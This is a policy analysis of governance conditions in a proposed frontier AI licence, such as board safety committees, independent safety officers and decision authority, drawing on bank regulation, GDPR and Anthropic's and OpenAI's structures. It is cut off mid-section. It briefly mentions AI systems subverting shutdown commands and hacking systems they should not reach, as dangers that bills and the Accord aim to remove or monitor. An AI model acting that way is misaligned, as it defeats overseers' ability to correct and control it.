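# Mandated safety governance structures as conditions of a frontier AI licence

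## What a governance condition on an AI licence is, and where the proposals stand

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In most countries they need no permission to train or release a model, but some legislators and policy analysts want to require a licence. A licence could set terms for the models, such as a limit on how much they may help someone plan a cyberattack. It could also set terms for the company, such as having a board committee on safety or a senior officer who can object to a release. Governance conditions are terms of this second kind, which cover how a company is organised and who makes its decisions.

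No government appears to have licensed frontier AI developers as such by the start of December 2026. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long worked under governance conditions, and much of the evidence on whether such conditions change conduct or merely produce paperwork comes from those industries.

### Licences, disclosure duties and pledges

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. A company must therefore show the authority that it meets the requirements before it can start.

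A disclosure duty gives the authority much less. The developer must publish or file something, and may then carry on more or less whatever the document contains. California's SB-53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, is mainly a law of this type. (A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it finds, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models.)

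A voluntary pledge gives the authority nothing to enforce. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, for example, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had done so and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The pledge itself gave no public body a way to penalise the six.

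Licence conditions also differ in when they apply. Some apply only once, before the licence is granted. For example, the applicant shows the authority an organisation chart that includes a safety officer, and the authority checks the officer's qualifications before granting the licence. Continuing conditions must be met for as long as the licence lasts. If the safety officer resigns and the company leaves the post empty, the company is in breach, at the latest when any grace period in the licence ends. Continuing conditions probably matter more for governance than for many physical requirements, because a company can change its reporting lines much faster than it can alter the walls of a secure data centre.

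The number of licences also matters. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a Lawfare legal analysis, divides frontier model development into three stages: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. A government could grant one licence at the outset, with requirements that apply through all three stages. It could require a separate licence for each stage, so that, in Smith's example, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Or it could license only deployment and review at that point how safely the developer had trained the model.

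Smith distrusts any scheme that looks only at deployment, because a thief can steal a model from a badly secured cluster during training. Checking a company's governance only at deployment may also be too late, since the authority may discover that nobody there had the power to stop a training run that has already finished. Separate licences give the authority three fixed occasions to examine the company, whereas a single licence makes it depend on inspections in between.

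### Four structures and the model that connects them

A frontier AI licence could require four governance structures. A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety risk and receive reports on it, like a bank's risk committee. A safety officer is a senior employee who assesses and challenges risk decisions and reports to someone outside the product business. A separated safety function is a team that tests models and reviews safeguards without answering to the managers responsible for shipping the product. Documented decision authority is the written right to approve, delay or stop a defined step, such as a training run or a release.

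The three lines model, familiar from banking, relates these pieces to each other. The first line is the people who run the activity and own its risks; in an AI company, these are the researchers and product managers. The second line, which includes the safety officer and the separated safety function, oversees and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

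Suppose a developer wants to release a model. The engineers who built it test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards and propose a release date. The safety officer's team reviews the results, perhaps repeats some of the tests, and objects if the safety margin looks thin. Some months later, internal auditors check whether the tests took place, whether any objection reached the right person, and whether anyone answered it. The board safety committee hears from all of these people, and the officer and auditors must be able to report to it without the chief executive changing what they say.

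In the usual version of the model, overseers advise and challenge but operating managers decide, so the managers can overrule a safety officer's objection. A company could give the officer a veto instead, but an officer who signs off releases becomes partly responsible for them and is then less well placed to criticise them from outside. Stelling and colleagues met this problem when they examined Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant training and deployment decisions. They could not tell whether the post belonged with the people who decide or the people who challenge. Documented decision authority is on the list because it is meant to settle such questions, although it is a document and the other three items are groups or people.

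### How much governance the licensing proposals asked for

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework for AI regulation. Smith cites it as a leading call for licensing advanced models, and describes licensing in general as registration with a government body that then requires certain practices during training and deployment.

His own list of such practices has three parts. The first is security, which covers secure facilities and hardware, controls on who can access a model, insider-threat programmes, and protection for the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second is evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model at regular intervals during training, before deployment and afterwards. The third is monitoring after release, for example of user inputs and model outputs. The insider-threat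 programmes and access controls affect how a company runs itself, but the list does not include a board committee, a safety officer or a rule about who has the authority to say no.

This is a little surprising, because Smith opens with a failure of governance. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he had returned and most of the directors had left. Smith takes the episode as a sign that self-regulation has limits and that government must act. It could equally be an argument for regulating boards, or a warning that a board's formal powers may not hold up the first time it seriously uses them.

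Smith's analysis can be used to argue for governance conditions, though he does not make that argument himself. He concedes that the science of evaluating AI models is at an early stage and that leading developers still discover new capabilities after release. He also points out that machine learning expertise is mostly in industry and academia, with little in the federal government. An authority in that position will struggle to write a good technical threshold, but it can much more easily find out whether a company has a safety officer, whom she reports to, and whether the company overruled her last quarter.

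However, a committee can act only on what the tests reveal, so if the evaluations are poor, the directors will know little more than the regulator. Requirements that are easy for outsiders to check also often take companies little effort to meet. Neither objection seems to rule out governance conditions, but together they suggest that such conditions would work better as a supplement to technical conditions than as a replacement.

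Since then, at least one of the early proposals has moved towards testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal unveiled in 2025. The Act would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. It would do little to regulate how those companies govern themselves internally.

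### The American position in December 2026

One section of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, provides that nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than the account in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, which reported that the order rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

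The section creates a voluntary scheme. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The sentence on licensing stops an agency from using this scheme as its legal basis for a licence. It does not forbid licensing, and an executive order could not prevent Congress from legislating for it. Still, the sentence shows fairly clearly what the administration wants.

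The most ambitious bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 5493 on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later. According to The Standard, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning roughly a system that exceeds human cognitive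 ability or could disempower humanity, and impose criminal penalties for violations.

The bill contains an authorisation scheme, but its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have presented it without governance conditions. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they want the new agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists the same tasks. These tasks all concern systems, and neither text mentions a safety committee, a safety officer or the right to approve a training run inside a company.

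Part of the explanation may be that the bill, as its sponsors describe it, would have the government approve products, much as a medicines regulator approves a drug. A banking supervisor licenses the bank itself, so it has an obvious reason to ask who runs it. An authority that approves one AI system at a time has less reason to ask, although a department with the power to write safety rules might still do so. Another federal draft, Representative Obernolte's *The Frontier Act*, proposes federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment, and lawyers who have summarised it list strong corporate governance among its principles.

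Neither version of the Sanders and Casar bill had left committee by November. The Los Angeles Times gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban as the party's first business, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, and a president who resists federal oversight can veto it.

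### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes the governance structures missing from the licensing proposals, though it does not license anyone. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out the accord's four layers, which fit the three lines model fairly well, with some gaps.

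The bottom layer consists of internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent the models from hacking or accessing systems they should not reach. This is first-line work, meaning that the people who run the activity are responsible for it.

An internal team above it makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work properly, and fixes any issues. The second line's job is to check other people's controls, but not quite to fix them, because a team that repairs a control and then certifies it is checking its own work. The three lines model exists largely to avoid this.

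The next layer is an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work. Here the Accord departs from the model, in which the auditors are employees. An external auditor has less to fear from the chief executive, but an internal auditor is there all year and is more likely to hear that someone let a problem through.

An independent board committee oversees the internal teams and the auditors and receives their reports. This role closely matches that of the board safety committee.

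These layers lack two of the four structures. The Accord creates an internal team but no safety officer with a separate reporting line, and no layer gives a named person the right to delay or stop a training run or a release. A signatory could therefore have all four layers working and still release a model over the objections of everyone in them.

The Accord is also voluntary. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and the signatories accepted only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. No authority can withhold anything from a company that drops them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A licence condition ought to carry less of that risk, because each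 company would be obeying a regulator and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

### What developers had without a mandate

Several developers had put some of these structures in writing well before the Accord. The fullest comparison is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, one of which is risk governance. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% means exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

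The median score for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. For governance it was 75%, the highest of the four areas and 55 points above the median. For risk analysis and evaluation it was only 39%. They plausibly suggest that this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some of the technical practice does not exist yet. If so, a governance mandate would require little beyond what one AI company or another has already promised.

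The scores for individual structures vary a great deal:

| Structure in the framework | Highest scores | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | nine of twelve at 10% or below |
| Management risk committee | G42 90%, Meta 25% | median 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Microsoft, G42 and Cohere 25% | eight of twelve at 0% |
| Central risk function | NVIDIA 50%, Naver 25% | median 0% |
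| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; G42 and Anthropic 25% | seven of twelve at 0% |
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | six companies at 75% | ten of twelve at 50% or above |

Going by these figures, a mandate would add most in the second and third lines, where officers, central risk functions and internal auditors are scarce. OpenAI, one of the two companies with a strong score for its board committee, has no score for internal audit.

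Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its actual practice deserves. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual published summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that comes second on governance with 38%. The paper discloses this, but it is a reason to trust that score slightly less. The Anthropic figures rest on a May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

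Frameworks also earn good marks for go/no-go protocols by naming the criteria for a release and the people who decide, but these marks do not show that anybody can stop those people. Stelling and colleagues conclude that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion without enough challenge from the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and recommends next steps, scored 90% as an advisory body. Under the same framework, OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, though the board may reverse the decision.

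## Board safety committees and directors with safety expertise

OpenAI's board can use its power to reverse a release only if the directors hear about the decision in time and understand it. A full board also has to deal with finance, pay and strategy, so it may hear too late or not understand the decision. A board safety committee gives the job of following release decisions to a few directors who have time for it.

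A company could satisfy a licence that required only "a board safety committee" by appointing its chief executive and two of his friends, sending them no reports and having them meet once a year. The licence therefore has to define who counts as independent, what the committee's charter contains, who reports to it, whether it can pay for outside advice, and whether it can block company decisions. American bank regulators have already drafted some of these terms.

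### The American bank rule

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires larger bank holding companies (companies that own banks) to have a board risk committee. Its *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) covers those with total assets of $50 billion to $100 billion, and its *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) covers larger ones. The committee terms are nearly identical in both.

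The committee must approve the company's risk-management policies, review them periodically and oversee the framework that puts them into practice. That framework must include processes for finding and reporting risks, making managers and employees responsible for them, keeping the risk function independent, and tying pay to risk management.

The committee must have a written charter approved by the full board. Risk must be its only function, so a bank cannot give the work to its audit committee. It must report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its decisions. It must also review a report, at least quarterly, from the chief risk officer, the senior executive who oversees the bank's risk limits and controls.

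At least one member must have experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The chair must be independent, which means they cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years or be an immediate relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The chair must also meet the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of an independent director if the company is listed, or a stock exchange's standard if it is not.

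At companies with $100 billion or more, the committee also covers liquidity risk, roughly the danger that a bank runs short of cash, but the full board must decide at least once a year how much of this risk the company may take. An AI licence could divide the work the same way, making the whole board responsible for deciding how much danger is acceptable and having the committee check whether the company stays within that limit.

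A company that reaches $50 billion has about two years to comply, until the first day of the ninth quarter afterwards, and one that reaches $100 billion has until the fifth quarter. A company stays subject to the rule until it has been below the threshold for four consecutive quarters, so it cannot escape by selling some assets just before a reporting date. An earlier version of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*, applied to listed companies from $10 billion.

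Regulation YY leaves gaps that a licence drafter would not want to copy. It requires "an independent committee", but the detailed tests of independence apply only to the chair. One person could be both the chair and the member with risk experience. The rule sets no minimum number of members and gives the committee no budget of its own and no power to block a transaction. It requires the bank to pay its chief risk officer in a way consistent with objective judgement, but has no similar term for the committee members who check the officer's work.

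The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, requires banks with $50 billion or more in assets to have at least two independent directors, according to *Banking Regulation 2025*, a guide by practising lawyers (O'Keefe, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025). The Office does not require the board's chair to be independent.

### Adapting the rule to an AI developer

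Total assets are a reasonable proxy for the damage a failing bank can do, but a poor one for the damage an AI company can do, since a company with few assets can rent the computers needed to train a dangerous model. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in the House bill to ban superintelligence, fits AI companies better.

Two years is also too long to wait for a committee. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company growing at close to that rate could be several times larger before a bank-style deadline arrived. Because a developer needs a licence before it starts the activity, the authority can require the committee to exist from the first day. The exit rule needs changing too, because a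 developer that stops training new models still holds the weights of the old ones. The duty to have a committee should probably last as long as the company stores or offers a model above the threshold.

Independence is harder to adapt because AI developers have unusually close ties with their suppliers and investors. The bank rule's tests cover jobs and family, and it relies on definitions from securities law and the stock exchanges for other business ties. When Anthropic listed its shares, it also sold $26 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. A retired executive of one of these companies might know a lot about AI but also own a large amount of stock whose value depends on AI companies continuing to buy chips. A licence could therefore exclude people with large holdings in the developer, its main suppliers or its rivals.

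Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 explanation of the company's governance, notes that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with those of stockholders. A safety committee member paid this way loses money by delaying a lucrative model. Paying members in cash would remove that incentive against delay at little expense.

The bank committee's main power is to approve policies. In an AI company, the equivalent would be approving the safety framework, including the test thresholds at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. Managers could then not loosen a threshold on their own just before a launch, but they would still judge whether a given model had crossed it. For example, if the framework forbids releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, managers might decide that their new model gives only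 modest help. A committee that meets quarterly might not learn of this judgement until two months after the model's release.

The committee needs reports when certain events happen as well as on fixed dates. It could receive one before a large training run begins, before each major release, after a serious incident, and whenever the safety officer objects. The White House Accord is better than the bank rule on who sends reports, since its committee hears from internal teams and auditors, while the bank committee is guaranteed a regular report from only one executive. Having several sources makes it harder for one manager to keep bad news from the directors. The Accord's committee is also meant to ensure that the company fixes any issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. However, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*,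 the Accord does not specify a single testing method, so directors may struggle to compare different companies' results.

A committee without its own budget has to ask management for money to check a test result it doubts. A licence could let the committee hire its own evaluators at the company's expense, and require the company to tell the regulator if it refuses to pay. The licence would also have to require the company to give the evaluators access to the unreleased model, since a budget alone would not provide it.

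A committee's power over a release could range from advice to a veto. If it can only advise, managers may ignore it. A veto is much stronger, but it would let two or three part-time directors overrule the whole board on a technical question. It would also compromise their independence as critics, as it would a safety officer's.

A power of delay seems better than either. The committee could hold up a release until the full board had met, seen the objection in writing and voted. The board would remain responsible, and directors who wanted to go ahead would have to record their support. The licence would need to set a time limit on delays, so that the committee could not use repeated delays as a veto, and a rule for ties. If a committee of two disagrees, the safer default is to delay the release.

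### Who would count as a safety expert

The simplest expertise test for an AI company would adapt the bank rule to require at least one committee member with experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of frontier AI systems. The bank rule works because there are many large financial firms, and people have been managing risk in them for decades. Only a handful of companies have trained a frontier model. Most people with direct experience of the risks got it at one of those companies, and many probably still own shares in it.

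The three-year gap that the bank rule requires for the chair makes the problem worse. An engineer who left a developer in 2023 would qualify, even though the models she worked on were far weaker than current ones, while one who left last spring and knows the current models would not.

Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the company's directors, gives some idea of how small the pool is. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews. They included Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and that Christiano left in April 2024 to run AI safety at the US government's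 AI Safety Institute.

Their successors are mostly distinguished in other fields. By October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the newest was Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, the blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of its members, though a central banker who has seen a financial crisis may judge experts' warnings better than most AI researchers would.

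A licence could widen the test to include people from other dangerous industries. A draft might run as follows:

> At least one member must have spent three of the past ten years assessing or managing severe risks from advanced AI systems, or from another technology whose failure could kill many people. If no member has experience with AI systems, the committee must appoint an adviser who does, at the company's expense. No member or adviser may hold shares in the licensee or a competitor, or have worked for the licensee in the past three years.

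People would argue over nearly every phrase. An academic who publishes papers on AI risk might count as "assessing" it, though she has never had to decide whether a product was safe enough to sell. Someone at an independent testing firm has more relevant experience, but her firm may depend on fees from the same developer. The ban on recent employees would also exclude safety researchers who resigned in protest, perhaps the people it is least meant to exclude. A drafter could exempt them, but a regulator would then have to decide which resignations were genuine protests.

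Anthropic's committee is a useful test of the draft. Its current members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the listing documents. Narasimhan would probably qualify, because drug companies test products that can kill people and have to persuade a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. Liddell's government post would not qualify him by itself, but the draft requires only one qualified member. If the draft accepted only experience with AI, the committee would probably fail, and Anthropic would have to find a third member in the small pool just described.

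The authority could avoid some of these problems by interviewing and approving members individually. But Smith's point that the federal government has little machine learning expertise applies here too. Officials can check whether a candidate owns shares more reliably than whether she would recognise a badly designed test. A drafter who accepts this would make the conflict rules strict and the expertise rules fairly loose, and rely on the adviser for any missing expertise.

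### Anthropic's trust and the committee beneath it

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which lets its directors balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In 2023 the company said this was not enough because directors are still not answerable to the public, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

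Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Under the 2023 plan, it would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

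By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the other three directors as Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investors' representative. The chief executive could break a tie, so if the board had split between the trust's directors and the others, the trust's side would have lost despite the trust's right to elect a majority. A simple remedy would be for a licence to set a deadline for filling vacancies and suspend the tie-break on safety questions until they are filled.

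Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the new structure, Founder LLC, a company the seven founders jointly control, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that ordinary investors have the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

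In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026), a blogger who uses Anthropic's products, points out that the company has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight. He concludes that only government oversight remains. This slightly understates the trust's role, but he is right that nobody outside a small group can now force a change. The founders' extra votes pass to ordinary shareholders only when fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC.

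Even with all four of its directors in place, the trust can influence a release only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, based on the listing documents, that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade their directors to oppose it, or replace them with people who would. That could take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day.

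It is less clear whether the trust has any direct power over the company's decisions. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The trust agreement is not public, according to loops, so it is hard for outsiders to know exactly what the trustees may do.

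Others may also be able to override the trust. Anthropic's 2023 design included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. By thezvi's reading of the listing documents, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust can constrain the founders only while enough employees refuse to join them.

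The safety and risk committee appears more independent than most of these arrangements. The trust elected both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, and neither is a founder or an executive. The founders and other managers have no vote on the committee, though they supply much of its information. But the committee has only two members, so it has no majority when they disagree.

The committee that handles nominations and corporate governance, however, includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", and controlled companies need not have an independent committee for that work. Anthropic created this arrangement to keep the board independent of investors, but it also exempts the company from a rule meant to keep the committee independent of management. A licence that relied on stock exchange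 rules to secure independent committees would allow the same exemption.

### The Accord's signatories

Anthropic now has a committee that roughly matches the one in the Accord, though the listing documents became public only weeks after the signing and Reuters did not link the committee to the Accord. OpenAI had a board committee well before the Accord, so it probably had to change little to meet the pledge. Meta, Nvidia and xAI had more to change, judging by the scores Stelling and colleagues gave them.

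Because the Accord is voluntary, a signatory does not have to prove that its committee exists. Anthropic revealed its committee's members because it was selling shares to the public and had to describe its governance in a filing. A licence could require every developer to file the committee's charter, members and meeting dates, which would cost very little. Records of what the committee asked for, and whether management did it, would be more useful to the regulator, but companies would be reluctant to hand these over unless the regulator kept them confidential.

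### Shareholders, information and removal

Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, and a committee member who delays a profitable model may seem to be working against the people who elected her. Public benefit status helps somewhat. Anthropic warns investors in its listing documents that it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its mission, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a similar warning that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought shares after reading this would have weak grounds to complain about a delay.

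The mandate can work without the developer becoming a public benefit corporation. Banks also have shareholders, and Regulation YY requires large ones to have a risk committee without changing whom their directors serve. A director who insists on a proper safety review can tell shareholders that the company would otherwise risk its licence, which is worth more to them than an earlier release. This argument protects the committee's existence better than its judgement, because a committee can meet every quarter, keep excellent records and always agree with the chief executive without breaching anything.

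Committees also depend on managers for most of what they know. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If the directors were right, even a board with the power to dismiss the chief executive could not be sure he was telling it everything it needed to know. To make directors less passive, the Federal Reserve expects the boards of bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets to manage their own information needs, as O'Keefe and colleagues put it. This means asking for what they want to know instead of accepting whatever management sends.

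For AI companies, the equivalent would be reports from several sources, private meetings with the safety officer and the external auditor, and the right to question any employee. These measures would make it harder to hide a known problem from the committee, but they would not help with a problem that nobody in the company had found, and managers could still bury an important result in a very long report.

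Directors who cause trouble may also lose their seats, as happened at OpenAI after the board fired Sam Altman. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the pressure to bring him back came from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable shares. Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening there too.

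Hadfield's caution seems right, because employees can threaten to leave and investors can threaten to withhold money from almost any company, whatever its legal structure. The trust would let Anthropic's trustees choose new directors after such a crisis, which OpenAI's departing directors could not count on. But it would not prevent the crisis, and the new directors would know that their predecessors had lost their seats in it.

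A licence could weaken the incentive to remove directors. It could require the company to tell the regulator within a day or two when a committee member left, and let the member explain the departure to the regulator in private despite any confidentiality agreement. The regulator could also block new model releases until the committee again had enough qualified members. In 2023, these rules would have given the people who wanted OpenAI's directors gone a reason to keep some of them, or at least to find replacements the regulator would accept, though the rules would not have persuaded employees to side with the board.

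## Independent safety officers and their right to escalate

Committee members who can speak privately to the regulator still need someone inside the company to tell them what has gone wrong, and this is a large part of a safety officer's job. The officer works at the company full time, so she can see a bad test result the day it arrives, whereas the directors may not meet for another two months. But she depends on the company for her salary, staff and access to the model, and managers who dislike her objections can use any of these against her.

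A licence has to specify who appoints, pays and dismisses the safety officer, whom she reports to, what information she may see, and what happens when the post is vacant.

### Appointment, dismissal and pay

Regulation YY requires large American banks to have a chief risk officer as well as a risk committee. The officer must have the same kind of experience as the committee's expert member (eCFR, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*).

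The rule covers the safety officer's pay but not her appointment or dismissal. A chief executive could appoint someone he expected to be docile and dismiss her six months later if she was not. An AI licence could let the chief executive propose a candidate but require the board safety committee to approve the appointment and any dismissal. The committee should also have to approve a pay cut, a transfer or a large reduction in her staff, because a company that cannot dismiss an officer can still leave her with nobody to run the tests.

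European data protection law gives stronger protection against dismissal. A data protection officer advises an organisation on its handling of personal data and monitors whether it obeys the law. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars the organisation from instructing the officer on how to do this work, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it.

An organisation barred from dismissing its safety officer for doing her job can still dismiss her for other reasons, such as fraud, so it has an incentive to describe an unwelcome officer as a poor manager. A court may have to work out the real reason long after she has gone. If a committee has to approve the dismissal beforehand, the organisation must persuade the committee while she is still in the post.

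The officer's other duties can also compromise her independence. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a company had dismissed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that an officer may have a conflict of interest if her other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. By the same reasoning, an AI company's safety officer should not also decide what the company trains.

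Pay is harder to settle for an officer than for committee members, who work part-time and can reasonably take cash. AI companies pay their senior staff largely in shares, so an officer on an ordinary cash salary may earn far less than the managers she has to challenge, and few good candidates would take the job. One compromise would be to value a senior executive's package on the day the officer is appointed and pay her that amount in cash over several years. This would cost the company more than a normal salary, but probably very little compared with training a frontier model.

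### Reporting lines and access to information

Regulation YY gives the chief risk officer two direct reporting lines, one to the risk committee and one to the chief executive. The same terms apply to banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules. The officer needs the chief executive's support to get ordinary problems fixed, and the committee's when the chief executive is the problem. But the committee meets only a few times a year and the chief executive is there every day, so the chief executive's opinion of the officer is likely to matter more.

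There is some evidence that reporting to the board matters. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officers reported to the board had higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive. Stock returns do not measure safety, and banks that chose to have them report to the board may have been more careful in other ways too. Still, a licence could easily adopt this arrangement. For example, the officer could send each report to the committee and the chief executive at the same time, and the chief executive could add comments but not change the report.

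The GDPR's rule is weaker. It requires the data protection officer to report to the "highest management level", which in many companies means the chief executive, so an officer with a complaint about the chief executive has no guaranteed way to escalate it further.

Article 38 of the GDPR is a more useful model for the officer's access to information. The organisation must involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every data protection issue, and must give her the resources to do her job, access to the data and the operations that use it, and the means to keep her expertise up to date. In an AI company, the equivalent would include advance notice of large training runs, full test records rather than a summary, and access to the unreleased model with its safeguards removed. It would also include a reserved share of the company's computing power, because repeating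 a large evaluation uses chips that product teams also want, and a manager could otherwise delay the officer's tests for weeks by putting them at the back of the queue.

### When nobody holds the post

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after a run on its deposits, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. In April 2022, the month the previous officer stepped down, the bank was in breach of its own limit on interest-rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, managers responded by changing their model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money at the bank, without reducing the risk itself.

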